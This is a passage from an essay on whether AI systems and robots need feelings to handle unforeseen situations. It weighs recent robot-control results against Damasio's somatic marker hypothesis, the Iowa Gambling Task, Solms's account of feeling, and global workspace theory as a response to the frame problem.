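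ProRAC did not always help. In a world where a robot moves between connected locations, GPT-4o's accuracy at tracking the whole state fell from 80% without ProRAC to 53% with it. Wu and Liu suspect that the long list of every connection between locations made it harder to extract the facts that mattered. If they are right, this is evidence that irrelevant detail does harm, but it is weak because the test may have been small. The two percentages would fit a test of only 15 questions, with the number of correct answers falling from 12 to 8.

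Wu and Liu used models from 2024, so their results are also weak evidence of how often current models make these errors. But the results show that the errors can occur in a system that learned from enormous amounts of text about a world where most things stay put.

### From a picture and an instruction to a movement

A robot has to extract the facts from its camera images. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a vision-language-action model as one that turns visual information and instructions into motor commands. Suppose someone tells a robot to put a mug on the table. The model typically divides the camera image into small patches and converts each patch, and each word of the instruction, into a list of numbers. Attention then combines these lists, and can give more weight to the patches that show the mug when it processes the word "mug".

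The model outputs numbers that specify the robot's next movement, such as 2 centimetres forward and 1 centimetre down, with the gripper kept open. The robot moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats. Developers train these models partly on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. If a person in a recording closed the gripper around a mug's handle, for example, training adjusts the model until it produces a similar movement from a similar picture.

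In the earlier case of the cup in the cupboard, this means no designer has to write down which features matter for which task. If the instruction changes from "make tea" to "clean the cupboard", the attention weights change with it. The infinite regress that worried Dreyfus doesn't arise either, because the network calculates the weights without needing a rule to select them, though the weights may still be wrong.

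### Metal brackets at Mercedes-Benz

In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind's Carolina Parada announced the company's newest vision-language-action model. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Gemini Robotics ER tracked the overall task while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the robot succeeded 96% of the time.

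The company did not disclose the number of trials, which greatly affects how precise the 96% figure is. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the true rate would probably be at least about 94%. It is also unclear whether the 96% refers to single brackets or whole containers. If it refers to single brackets and each container needs ten, the robot would fill only about two-thirds of the containers without a mistake.

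Still, sorting parts on a working production line is useful work, and nobody has suggested that the robot needed to feel anything to do it. The trial is much weaker evidence about unforeseen situations, because factories are orderly and the developers knew the task. Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of the robot's maker, Apptronik, said that performance improved a great deal after a few weeks of extra training and fell only slightly on the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). A robot would not have those weeks of training for a situation that arose without warning.

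The model does worse on some other tasks. It closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, moved a hanging mug to a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The previous model had never completed the lid or dustpan task. The product page for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertises that the model can complete "unexpected, changeable, and complex tasks", but gives no success rate for unexpected ones.

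### New rooms and unfamiliar drawers

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test closer to unforeseen situations. General-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

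To score well, a model has to apply what it has learned in rooms it has not seen. Its notes and code are abstractions that it writes itself, and they have to omit details specific to the practice scenes and keep what still applies in the new ones. The tasks stay the same, however, so the test can show how a model copes with an unfamiliar kitchen but not with an unexpected event such as a kitchen fire. The test also runs in simulation, where nothing can break.

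Tests in real homes have revealed more mundane failures. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. The robots could clean up kitchens and bedrooms, but they could not manage some drawer handles. A robot sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away, or blocked its own view of a spill with the arm it was using to wipe it. Like the Waymo car that lost sight of the police officer, a robot in that position has to remember what it can no longer see.

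The newest results on real robots are better, though still far from reliable. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. It also improved at pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. This requires using the fact that things on a towel move with it, the same kind of fact that R1 had about the wagon but did not use.

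Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks. In August 2026, the best system completed a quarter of the tasks reliably, meaning in at least four attempts out of five. Three months later the figure was 43%, after rising only eight percentage points in the whole of the previous year. This improvement came without anyone adding feelings to the robots. The best system still can't do most of the tasks reliably, but it would be rash to treat today's failures as permanent.

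### The same robot with written rules

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a small test comparing learned control with software written by people, using a two-armed robot that had to select objects. On the harder version of the task, the conventional software succeeded in 30% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra, working from camera images, succeeded in 90%.

When Astra instead had to choose from a set of ready-made movements using text descriptions, it scored only 25%, and on an easier version of the task. This result, like Miracchi's dinner invitations and Cyc's missing staircase, suggests that describing a situation in words can lose information the robot needs. The comparison comes from a company that sells services to AI developers, and a better programmer might have written better conventional software. But the difference is large and favours letting the model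 select the features.

Learned control still needs conventional code. In most demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra decides where the robot's hand should go, and ordinary software calculates the joint movements to get it there. When someone had Astra control a four-legged robot's walking directly, 50 times a second, the model was too slow and the robot ran for only five seconds, as 机器之心 reported in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

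According to the same report, Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. In both tests, it was obvious which objects mattered. The puzzle piece was harder because it required precise contact and control of force. Many of the failures of today's robots may be of this kind, in which case they are evidence about hands and sensors more than about relevance.

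### Values as relevance filters

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) offers an explanation of how language models find what is relevant without feeling anything. He defines values as systematic preferences for some options over others, and argues that they work as relevance filters. For example, an animal spits out bitter food because it tastes bad, without examining every possible consequence of eating it. Natural selection produced many such filters, because animals that examined everything, or ignored the wrong things, were less likely to survive.

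Heylighen uses a calculation to show why some filter is necessary. If a model writes a 500-word answer with 10,000 possible words at each position, there are 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible answers, far too many for any computer to evaluate. A language model instead scores the possible next words, picks a likely one and repeats, so it needs only about 5 million scores for the whole answer.

This only helps if the likely words are also good ones. Heylighen thinks they usually are, because the model learned from texts by people who had already selected what was worth saying. A recipe mentions the oven temperature but not the colour of the kitchen walls, so the model learns what matters to cooks along with the facts. Developers then strengthen this selectivity by rewarding answers that people prefer.

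However, he denies that language models are sentient. In his view, feelings belong to systems that must constantly maintain themselves to stay alive, because things can go well or badly for them. A prompt does not threaten or help a language model's survival. If a model writes that it is anxious and the user deletes the conversation, nothing in the model is different afterwards. He does not think a robot body would change this, because a robot needs only a charged battery, while an animal has to keep rebuilding itself.

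The account of relevance seems right but incomplete, because a likely response is not always a relevant one. Drivers usually pull over after a minor side collision, and the Cruise car did so with a woman underneath it. A filter shaped by people's past choices will tend to work in situations like those they wrote about. Heylighen says that models have "side-stepped" the frame problem, which is more accurate than saying they have solved it.

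His argument about sentience depends on a disputed theory of what feeling requires, and whether such models have phenomenal states is a separate question. If he is right about both matters, language models are a counterexample to the claim that feeling is necessary whenever they cope with something new. If they do feel, their successes would not show whether feeling is necessary.

### Borrowed from beings who feel

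A defender of the necessity claim could reply that this filtering comes from people, who wrote about burns, hunger and grief because these things hurt. A model that gives weight to a hot pan may be reusing a distinction that someone first drew by feeling pain. Heylighen's statement that models have "acquired preferences" and lack "inherent values" fits this reply. Seager made a similar complaint about frames, where the programmer selects what is relevant.

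The reply may be correct about where the filter came from, but the necessity claim is about what an agent needs in order to act. A blind person can find their way with a raised map made by someone who surveyed the streets by sight. Similarly, a robot that avoids a hot pan because of what people have written does not need to have been burned.

The filter also probably did not begin with feeling. Heylighen traces values back to organisms as simple as bacteria, which change direction when the concentration of food around them falls, and few people think that bacteria feel hungry. If he is right, living things separated what mattered to them from what didn't before any of them felt anything, and feeling came later as one way of doing so. When people write about a burn, they draw on information about the pan as well as on the pain, so the text does not show whether the model's success depends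 on the information or the pain.

If the reply is right that language models only borrow their sense of relevance, they should do badly where people have written nothing useful, and a being with feelings of its own should do better. The robot tests so far do not support this prediction. Astra had difficulty with the puzzle piece because the task required precise contact, and people have plenty of experience with puzzles. A proper test would use situations that are new to people as well, and give the people and the machine the same information.

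### Training as engineering and as abstraction

A defender of the engineering claim could argue that some of this is a success for software abstraction. A trained network certainly abstracts, since it can respond in the same way to mugs of many shapes and colours, though the programmer didn't choose which features it ignores.

It seems fair to call training a robot engineering too. Engineers write the attention formula, collect the recordings, decide what counts as success, measure the failures and train the model again. None of these steps refers to feeling. But the work is in some ways like breeding dogs. A breeder chooses which dogs to mate and keeps the puppies that herd sheep well, without knowing how their brains do it. This does not show that the dogs feel nothing. Similarly, producing a robot by training does not show that it has no phenomenal states, only that the engineers did not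 have to put any in deliberately.

With separation logic, a programmer can prove that a procedure leaves the rest of memory alone, including parts that nobody has thought about. No comparable proof covers the learned abstractions of a large network that controls a robot in a kitchen, so the developers have to rely on tests, and somebody has to think of the situations to test. The coverage argument therefore applies to the tests even when it no longer applies to the robot's responses. The robot may respond well to a situation that nobody foresaw, but nobody can have tested it in that situation beforehand.

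## Feelings as a guide to what matters: patients, theories and a learning experiment

People still handle unfamiliar situations better than most robots do, and several philosophers and neuroscientists think emotions are the reason. In an early version of this idea, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa suggested in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotions spare people the work that defeated R2D1 by making a few features of a situation stand out and keeping the rest out of mind. Someone who hears footsteps behind them in a dark street thinks about the footsteps and the nearest lit doorway, not the prices in the shop windows.

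Seager, who develops the proposal, explains it by comparing it with vision. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Measuring the lines does not remove the illusion, because the visual system uses only limited information and does not draw on what the person knows. This limitation also helps make vision fast. De Sousa thought that emotions temporarily restrict thinking in a similar way, so fear keeps a person's attention on the footsteps even if they know the street is safe.

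Inborn reactions could not cover every situation in modern life, so de Sousa added what he called paradigm scenarios. Children learn from daily life, and later from stories and art, which emotions go with which situations and how people normally respond. A pilot can therefore learn to feel terror at a red light on the instrument panel. The theory also allows for mistakes. The worker who lit a cigarette lighter inside a petrol tanker may have lacked the fear that would have brought the vapour to mind.

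In Seager's version, emotions detect what the surroundings offer a particular creature, for good or ill. A snarling dog, a cliff edge and the pilot's red light have little in common physically, but all three look dangerous. Grouping them this way is a useful abstraction, and it works much like Heylighen's relevance filters. However, Seager admits that it is a big assumption that emotions point to what is really relevant, and that nobody can yet explain how the brain does it. The theory describes what a solution to the wide frame problem would achieve more than how to build one.

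### A patient who could not decide

The best-known evidence comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who described a patient he called Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Surgeons had removed a brain tumour and damaged frontal lobe tissue from Elliot. He still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but at work he could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date or by size. He lost his job, his savings and his marriage, and described all this without distress. He told Damasio that subjects that had once moved him no longer did. When given a social problem in the laboratory, he could list many sensible responses, but he said afterwards that he still wouldn't know what to do.

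Another patient with similar damage spent most of half an hour weighing up two dates for his next appointment. When Damasio suggested one of them, the patient accepted it at once. Yet the same man had driven to the laboratory on icy roads, calmly following the correct procedure while another driver braked in panic and skidded. A lack of emotion seems to have made it harder for him to choose a date but easier to drive on ice.

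Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, and the brain links that reaction to the choice. If the person later considers something similar, a trace of the reaction returns and marks the option as bad. Options similar to choices that turned out well are marked as good in the same way. People can then drop most of the bad options without thinking through their consequences.

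Markers could save a lot of work. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions, each action has ten consequences, and each consequence has ten more. Examining them all takes 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 steps. If markers eliminate eight of every ten options as soon as they come up, the agent examines ten actions and follows up two. It then examines their 20 consequences, follows up four, and examines 40 more, for a total of 70 steps. But a number attached to each option would save just as much work, and chess programs have long used numerical scores to decide which lines of play to abandon.

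The patients are also less helpless than the somatic marker hypothesis might suggest. Ransom, in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, points out that they found reasonable solutions to moral, social and practical problems in the laboratory, and went wrong mainly in decisions about their own lives. If these patients cannot use somatic markers, then people can solve many problems without them.

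### Four decks of cards

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed the Iowa Gambling Task to study this difficulty in the laboratory. A player picks 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks and tries to win as much money as possible. Every card pays something, but some also carry a loss, and the player must find out which decks are worth choosing. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the original payoffs.

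| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in each ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | $250 lost |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | $250 lost |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 each | $250 won |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | $250 won |

At these rates, a player would lose $2,500 over 100 cards from A and B and win $2,500 over 100 cards from C and D. Healthy players gradually moved to C and D. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, kept preferring A and B.

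In a 1997 study, Bechara and colleagues also measured how much the players' skin sweated. Healthy players began to sweat more before picking from a bad deck, which suggested that their bodies were warning them. According to *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, Bechara's team reported that this response appeared before players could express any idea of a good strategy. *Working Memory in the Processing of the Iowa Gambling Task* puts the first hunches at around the fiftieth card. The patients did not develop the warning response. Some eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose from them.

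Tiago Maia and James McClelland objected in 2004 that the players knew more than Bechara's team had realised. Bechara's team had asked open questions about what players knew and felt, and a player with a rough but useful idea might have answered vaguely. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes how Maia and McClelland instead asked players to rate each deck, explain the rating, and estimate the deck's average result and how many losses to expect in ten cards. They found that players who chose well could nearly always report enough about the decks to explain their choices. The later study of learning on the task also found that better choices followed knowledge of the decks, not a difference in bodily responses.

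This is a serious objection to the claim that bodily reactions come before conscious knowledge. It does not explain why the patients did badly, but *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* offers a possible reason. The first eight cards of deck B pay a total of $800 with no losses, and the ninth costs $1,250. A good player has to abandon a deck that looked excellent, and patients with this kind of damage are often slow to reverse what they have learned. They might have kept choosing B even if their emotions were working normally.

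Neither account gives much support to the necessity claim. If Bechara is right, players were first guided by a bodily signal they could not yet report, and it may have worked without their feeling it. If Maia and McClelland are right, players had information they could report and use, which is access consciousness. Feelings may have accompanied either process, but the experiment does not separate them from the process.

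A simple program can also play the game well. It could take ten cards from each deck and calculate the average result per card, which would be a loss of $25 for A and B and a gain of $25 for C and D. It would then pick only from C and D. The Iowa Gambling Task can therefore help show how people make such choices, but it cannot show that an agent needs feelings to make them.

### The right emotion for the context

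Ransom's main objection is that emotions depend on context. A knife is useful to someone making supper but frightening in the hand of an attacker. A person will have both good and bad markers for knives, so something must determine which one to retrieve. She also borrows an example from Charles Darwin, who noted that neither soup nor a beard is disgusting, but soup in a beard is. If the brain has to recognise the context before it can produce the right emotion, it cannot use that emotion to recognise the context.

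She considers the reply that some emotions need no context. A rabbit that sees a hawk swooping runs away whatever it was doing. But few things are as uniformly bad for people as hawks are for rabbits, and running away on sight is close to a reflex. The necessity claim concerns flexible responses to new situations, so this example gives it little support.

Ransom does think that emotions help within a context, in Wheeler's sense, by reducing the number of options a person considers. Even there, they are one influence among several. Most people never consider commuting by private helicopter, because they can't afford it, not because the idea feels bad. Some decisions stir no emotion, and feelings about an option don't settle what a person does, since people go to frightening films and give up cigarettes they enjoy.

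A defender of emotions could answer the argument about context by appealing to a learned recogniser, as in the reply to Dreyfus. The raised arm, the stranger's face and the knife might together trigger fear without the brain first labelling the scene an attack, so the emotion would be part of how the brain recognises the context. This seems a good reply, and it means Ransom's conclusion that emotions give no help between contexts is too strong. But the difficult part is recognising the context, which the learned recogniser does, and a robot could use its output to change priorities whether or not it felt afraid.

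### When nothing matters

Another argument for feeling concerns motivation more than attention. Even an agent that plans brilliantly needs a reason to hunt. Its body needs food, and it will die without it, but a pure reasoning system has no reason to care about dying. In this motivational regress, each reason depends on a further one, so the planner has no reason to act unless something matters to it for its own sake. On this argument, pain and pleasure end the regress because a creature that feels them doesn't need a further reason to care.

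The argument also rejects two alternatives. One is a bare signal that water reserves are at 3%, which would give the planner information but no reason to act. The other is a single overall goal, which evolution could not install because no part of the body measures an animal's total chance of leaving descendants. Evolution could instead add separate signals, such as hunger, fear and loneliness, and make each of them compelling.

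Two neurological conditions seem to support this. People with pain asymbolia can tell that a pinprick is painful but do not mind it, and may fail to protect themselves from injury. People with akinetic mutism are awake and can follow events with their eyes, but hardly speak or move. In *Motivation of extended behaviors by anterior cingulate cortex* (2012), Clay Holroyd and Nick Yeung quote a report on a woman who recovered, which says she had been able to follow conversations but had felt no will to reply because nothing "mattered".

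These cases are good evidence that people need valence, the goodness or badness of a state for the system in it, but weaker evidence that valence has to be felt. The damage may have removed both the unpleasant feeling and the process that gives an injury priority, just as a seizure can remove both feeling and access. Pain asymbolia even suggests that a phenomenal state is not enough, since patients still report a sensation of pain but it does not motivate them.

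The regress has a simple answer for robots. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery falls below 20% because its program makes it do so, and it needs no further reason to care about the battery. A more flexible robot could score each plan against several goals, such as finishing the kitchen and keeping enough charge to get back, and choose the plan with the highest total. An engineer can set the weight of each goal or have the robot learn the weights.

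The planner can act on the score without stalling, even if, as a defender might say, the score does not really matter to the robot. The argument also relies on what evolution could not do, whereas engineers can give a machine an overall goal from the start. It may help explain why animals came to feel, but it gives little reason to think that robots must feel.

### Smoke in a building

In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019), the neuropsychologist Mark Solms argues that feeling helps animals deal with unforeseen situations. He accepts that reflexes are enough when events are predictable. The body regulates blood pressure without any feeling, for example. But reflexes fail in what he calls "unpredicted contexts", where an animal has to choose. Moving away from the state its body needs then feels bad and returning to it feels good, so the animal can tell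 how it is doing while it still has time to change course.

*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with animals in a burning building. Normally, breathing keeps blood gases in balance, but in thick smoke it doesn't. Animals without feeling would try things more or less at random, and only the lucky ones would survive. An animal that feels itself suffocating can go left, notice that the feeling is getting worse, and turn back.

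This is the closest anyone in this debate comes to arguing for step 3. An animal that can tell better from worse can respond to a fire that nobody foresaw. But a robot could do the same with a gas sensor. If the reading rises from 8 to 9 when the robot goes left and falls to 6 when it goes right, it should keep going right. Someone has to decide in advance that the gas matters, but what matters to animals also had to be set in advance, through evolution.

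Solms and colleagues reply that a complex animal cannot rely on one reading, because it has several needs, and meeting one doesn't make up for neglecting another. Suppose one animal scores 8 out of 10 for overheating and 2 for suffocation, and another scores 2 and 8. Both total 10, but the first needs to cool down and the second needs air. The animal must therefore keep its needs separate and prioritize one at a time. For example, a lecturer with a full bladder may not notice it until the talk is over, unless the need becomes too acute.

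They argue that needs which differ in kind are distinguished by quality, and that this may be where the different qualities of feeling come from. However, "quality" seems to mean both a difference in kind and a way of feeling. Height and weight differ in kind, and a spreadsheet can store them in separate columns without feeling anything. The argument shows that an agent must represent its needs separately, but not that each need must feel like something.

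Solms nearly conceded this in 2019, when he wrote that unfelt states could conceivably serve the same function if evolution had found another way. He compared feeling to legs, which are not the only possible way to move around. This is a reasonable position on animals, but it does not support the claim that feeling is necessary.

His evidence also suggests that feeling would not be enough by itself. He thinks feeling arises in the upper brainstem, partly because children born with almost no cerebral cortex smile, laugh, fuss and prefer particular toys and tunes. If they do feel, as he argues, their feelings do not enable them to plan for new situations as most people can. This is weak evidence, because their severe physical disabilities limit what they can do and show.

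### An artificial agent with three needs

Solms's team at the University of Cape Town is trying to build an agent on these principles. Bracher and Tomes (2023), in *Esteemed Oppenheimer Memorial Trust grant for UCT Neuroscience Institute's Mark Solms*, reported a grant of 1.9 million rand for the work. The agent operates in a very simple simulated world, where it must meet three competing needs to "survive". It can't observe the state of its simulated body directly, so it has to infer that state from limited signals, decide which need is most pressing, and adjust its plans as its confidence in them rises or falls.

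To look for feeling in an agent that cannot talk, the team considered a test from animal research. Zebrafish return to a place where they have received a drug such as cocaine, although the drug meets none of their nutritional needs. Many researchers infer that the fish like how it feels. In a straw poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu on non-human consciousness, experts chose this test as the most compelling evidence.

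The equivalent for the artificial agent would be a place with the signals that used to accompany something it needed, but without the thing itself. Solms and colleagues predict that the agent would keep going back until the unmet need grew large enough to override the misleading signals. Their September 2026 paper reports no results.

They also say that passing the test would not show that the agent felt anything, because a machine without feelings would behave the same way if a faulty sensor registered the drug as food. They judge by the mechanism instead. The agent has a model of its own body that can be wrong, it has several distinct needs, and it acts on its uncertainty about them. They think such an agent may plausibly have a point of view, and therefore feelings.

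The first part of this is common in robots. The Waymo car that lost sight of a police officer also had a wrong model of the world, and few people would infer that it had a felt point of view. Adding needs and uncertainty makes the proposal more interesting, but the step from that combination to feeling depends on Solms's theory. If the theory is right, engineers could create feeling without separately planning to. We would still need another argument to show that a robot without this mechanism could not cope.

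### Why feel it as well?

In *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining* (2011), Harnad extends his blog's point about robots that withdraw a damaged limb to more complicated behaviour. He says a mechanism could also remember a burn, avoid fires in future and even tell other people about them, and he asks what feeling would add to this.

Harnad then imagines a robot that can, for an entire lifetime, do everything a person can do, and supposes that it also feels. An explanation of its sensors, memory and learning would still account for everything it does, but not for why it feels. Feeling could have a separate causal role if the mind exerted its own force on matter, but there is no evidence of such a force. He concludes that feeling has no causal role in a complete explanation of behaviour.

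Solms thinks that a feeling and the brain process behind it are two appearances of one thing, as lightning and thunder are, so he would deny that the feeling is something separate. It would then be a mistake to ask what the feeling adds to the process, like asking what thunder adds to the electrical discharge. He also says it makes no sense to ask why feelings do not occur without being felt.

This is a fair reply to the charge that feeling does nothing in people. If the feeling is the process, it has all the effects the process has. But the reply about unfelt feelings works only because of what the word "feeling" means. One can still ask whether an unfelt process could register a need and change an agent's priorities, and Solms has already granted that this is conceivable. Harnad's conclusion is also stronger than the engineering claim requires, because feeling could be indispensable in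 people but not in every machine, just as water is indispensable in Block's hydraulic computer but not in every computer.

### Networks that affect their own learning

In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Kingson Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven came closer to testing this by giving artificial neural networks something resembling a need. The networks had to classify pictures of handwritten digits or items of clothing. Ordinarily, a programmer sets the learning rate, which determines how much a network changes after each correction. Here, each network's learning rate depended directly on the pictures it received and how it classified them, so its answers affected how well it could go on learning.

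The researchers then changed the correct answers during training, which is known as concept shift. A picture that had counted as a 3 might now count as a 7, so the network had to unlearn the old answer and learn the new one. The networks that affected their own learning adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the answers changed most often. They also did better when the pace of change varied.

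A simple calculation suggests why an adjustable learning rate could help. Suppose a quantity's correct value jumps from 0 to 1, and each correction closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. If the share is 10%, the network's estimate is 0.1 after one correction and about 0.65 after ten. If it is 50%, the estimate is 0.5 after one and 0.999 after ten. A high rate is better just after a change, but it also makes the network overreact to an odd example when nothing has changed. A network that raises and lowers its rate at the right times can avoid some of the slow correction and some of the overreaction.

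The experiment supports part of what Damasio and Solms believe. Giving a system states that are better or worse for its own working can help it adapt when its old responses stop being right. We can describe these states as having valence, because they affect how well the network functions and it learns to regulate them. But we can explain the result in terms of pictures, classifications and a changing learning rate, without assuming that the network feels better or worse. Unless someone can show that this kind of regulation always involves feeling, the result favours the engineering claim.

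The experiment was also much simpler than what a robot would face in an unfamiliar street. The researchers chose the pictures and the possible answers, and changed only which answer went with which picture. The network did not have to discover that a feature nobody had thought of had become relevant. It is also unclear whether the network needed to have anything at stake. A programmer could write a rule that raises an ordinary network's learning rate whenever its errors become more frequent. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from the changing rate and not from the network's vulnerability.

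## The global workspace: a software design modelled on consciousness

De Sousa, Damasio and Solms think that feeling helps people find what matters. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, is instead about how information moves around the brain. In *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, Shanahan and Baars (2005) offered it as an answer to Jerry Fodor, who doubted that any known kind of computation could find what is relevant.

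### Fodor's argument

Fodor thought that some mental processes, such as working out the grammar of a sentence, use only a limited stock of information. Others, such as deciding what to believe or noticing an analogy, can draw on anything a person knows.

1. Any belief may bear on any other. Clouds are a reason to take an umbrella, but a friend's promise of a lift may make one unnecessary.
2. A procedure that consults only a fixed part of a person's beliefs will therefore sometimes miss what matters.
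3. A procedure that consults all of them would take far too long.
4. So neither procedure can explain how people find the relevant ones.

Fodor called the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He concluded that thought in general is probably not computation, and that it was a mystery what cognitive science should try next.

Shanahan and Baars accept that thinking can draw on anything, but they reject step 3. A large store of facts is not necessarily slow to search. If a computer keeps a billion facts in a sorted tree, each comparison rules out half of the remaining facts, so it can find any one of them in about 30 comparisons. Search engines find pages among billions in a fraction of a second.

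This is a good reply if the trouble is only the number of beliefs. But a sorted tree helps only if the program already has the right search term. A search for "clouds" may return facts about rain, but probably not the friend's promise. It also can't return a fact that the program has never stored. Dennett's R1, for example, would have to infer that pulling the wagon out brings the bomb with it. Shanahan and Baars set such unstored conclusions aside, partly because people miss many of them too. People do miss many, but most would realize that the bomb would come out with the wagon.

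They don't rely on sorted trees, though, because the brain plainly doesn't use them. They mainly object that Fodor seems to imagine one central process that has to fetch every relevant fact itself.

### Specialists, competition and broadcast

In a global workspace, many specialist processes run at the same time, and each looks for one sort of thing. A simple version works like this:

1. Each specialist compares the current situation with what it looks for.
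2. If it finds something, it assigns a number to how relevant that is.
3. The specialist with the highest number wins access to the workspace.
4. The workspace broadcasts the winner's information to all the specialists.
5. They respond to the broadcast, and the next round begins.

Shanahan and Baars give the example of an inkblot that looks like an elephant. A central process might check whether the blot is a face, then a butterfly, and so on until it reached elephants. In their design, a specialist process for elephant shapes is always running, so the system can recognise the elephant without first choosing to check for one.

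Running the specialists in parallel saves a lot of time. If comparing the situation with one memory takes a millisecond, a million comparisons take about 17 minutes in sequence but only a millisecond if they all happen at once. A program called MAC/FAC, for "many are called, few are chosen", finds analogies in a similar way. It makes a quick, crude comparison with every stored case, then examines the best few closely. Shanahan and Baars admit that other parallel designs would suit MAC/FAC just as well, so its speed is not evidence for a workspace design specifically. They think a program called LISA is closer to a workspace, because it holds one statement at a time in a small working memory while everything in its long-term memory responds to it.

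### The bomb on the wagon again

Suppose R1 has a workspace, and its planning specialist proposes pulling the wagon out of the room. The proposal wins the first round and reaches every other specialist. Three of them respond:

| Specialist | Response | Relevance it assigns |
|---|---|---|
| Things that move together | The bomb will come out with the wagon | 0.9 |
| Noise | The wheels will squeak | 0.2 |
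| Colour | The walls will stay the same colour | 0.0 |

In the second round, the news about the bomb wins the competition for the workspace. Once the workspace has broadcast it, a specialist for danger can respond that the explosion would destroy the battery, and the planner can propose lifting the battery off the wagon first. The fact about the walls loses the competition, so the robot doesn't have to put it on a list of irrelevant implications like the one R2D1 had to make.

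All this must happen before the robot pulls anything. In *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, Shanahan (2006) added a way for an agent to rehearse its actions internally, which R1 would need here.

The weak point is the figure of 0.9. The specialist for things that move together predicts that the bomb will move but has no information that bombs explode, so it might also give 0.9 to a layer of dust on the wagon. The danger specialist can recognise a bomb, but it receives the prediction that this one will move only if that prediction wins a round. A designer could have the danger specialist broadcast "there is a bomb here" as soon as the robot enters the room, and have the other specialists give more weight to anything involving the bomb. That might well work, but the designer would have to know in advance that bombs matter.

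### Too many specialists

Peter Hankins, who writes the blog Conscious Entities, similarly objects that a workspace replaces R1D1's need for endless time with a need for endless specialists. If the designer provides one for every possible surprise, many will be sending signals at any moment, and they will drown out the signal about the bomb. Keeping only the relevant specialists, or attending only to the relevant signals, would require already knowing what is relevant.

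Many irrelevant specialists could drown out the bomb specialist even if each one rarely makes a mistake. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistakenly assigning itself a higher number than the bomb specialist does, independently of the others. With ten irrelevant specialists, the bomb specialist wins 99% of the time. With 1,000 it wins only 37% of the time, and with 10,000 it almost never wins. For it to win 99% of the time against 10,000, each one's chance of making this mistake would have to be only about 1 in a million.

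Keeping the number of specialists manageable is easier than making them accurate. One specialist for things that move together covers bombs, vases and sleeping cats, much as one rule in logic covers many situations. Lloyd Rice, commenting on Hankins's post, guessed that a person might need several thousand specialists, but not millions, because each person's experience is limited. He suggested that they could be small neural networks that respond to approximate matches. But at the error rate above, even 3,000 specialists would drown out the warning about 95% of the time, so the numbers they assign have to be very accurate.

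Hankins considers a way to avoid defining the specialists in advance. The immune system produces a huge variety of antibodies at random and then multiplies the ones that fit an invader. Specialists might arise by chance in the same way. But he points out that the immune system only has to react to whatever is foreign, which is much easier to define than what is relevant to a robot.

### Who sets the numbers?

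Some recent systems leave the programmer to decide what is relevant. *Cognibit* (2026) describes a social-networking system with a workspace in which each module calculates its own importance from a formula, such as 0.2 + 0.8 × emotional intensity for the emotion module. The system later adjusts the weights in favour of modules that keep succeeding, but somebody chose the formula, so relevance is still specified by hand.

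Training is a better reply to Hankins, because a network can learn both what to detect and how much weight to give it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) tested a small language model with a built-in workspace. The model answered questions about simple worlds of four objects, four people and four places. One module could read only who held each object, and another could read only where each person was, so answering "Where is the football?" required both modules.

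The model answered 98% of such questions correctly. When the researchers switched the workspace off, it answered only 21–27% correctly. The best possible guessing from the answering module's facts alone would have scored 46–53%, so the model had come to depend on the workspace more than the design required.

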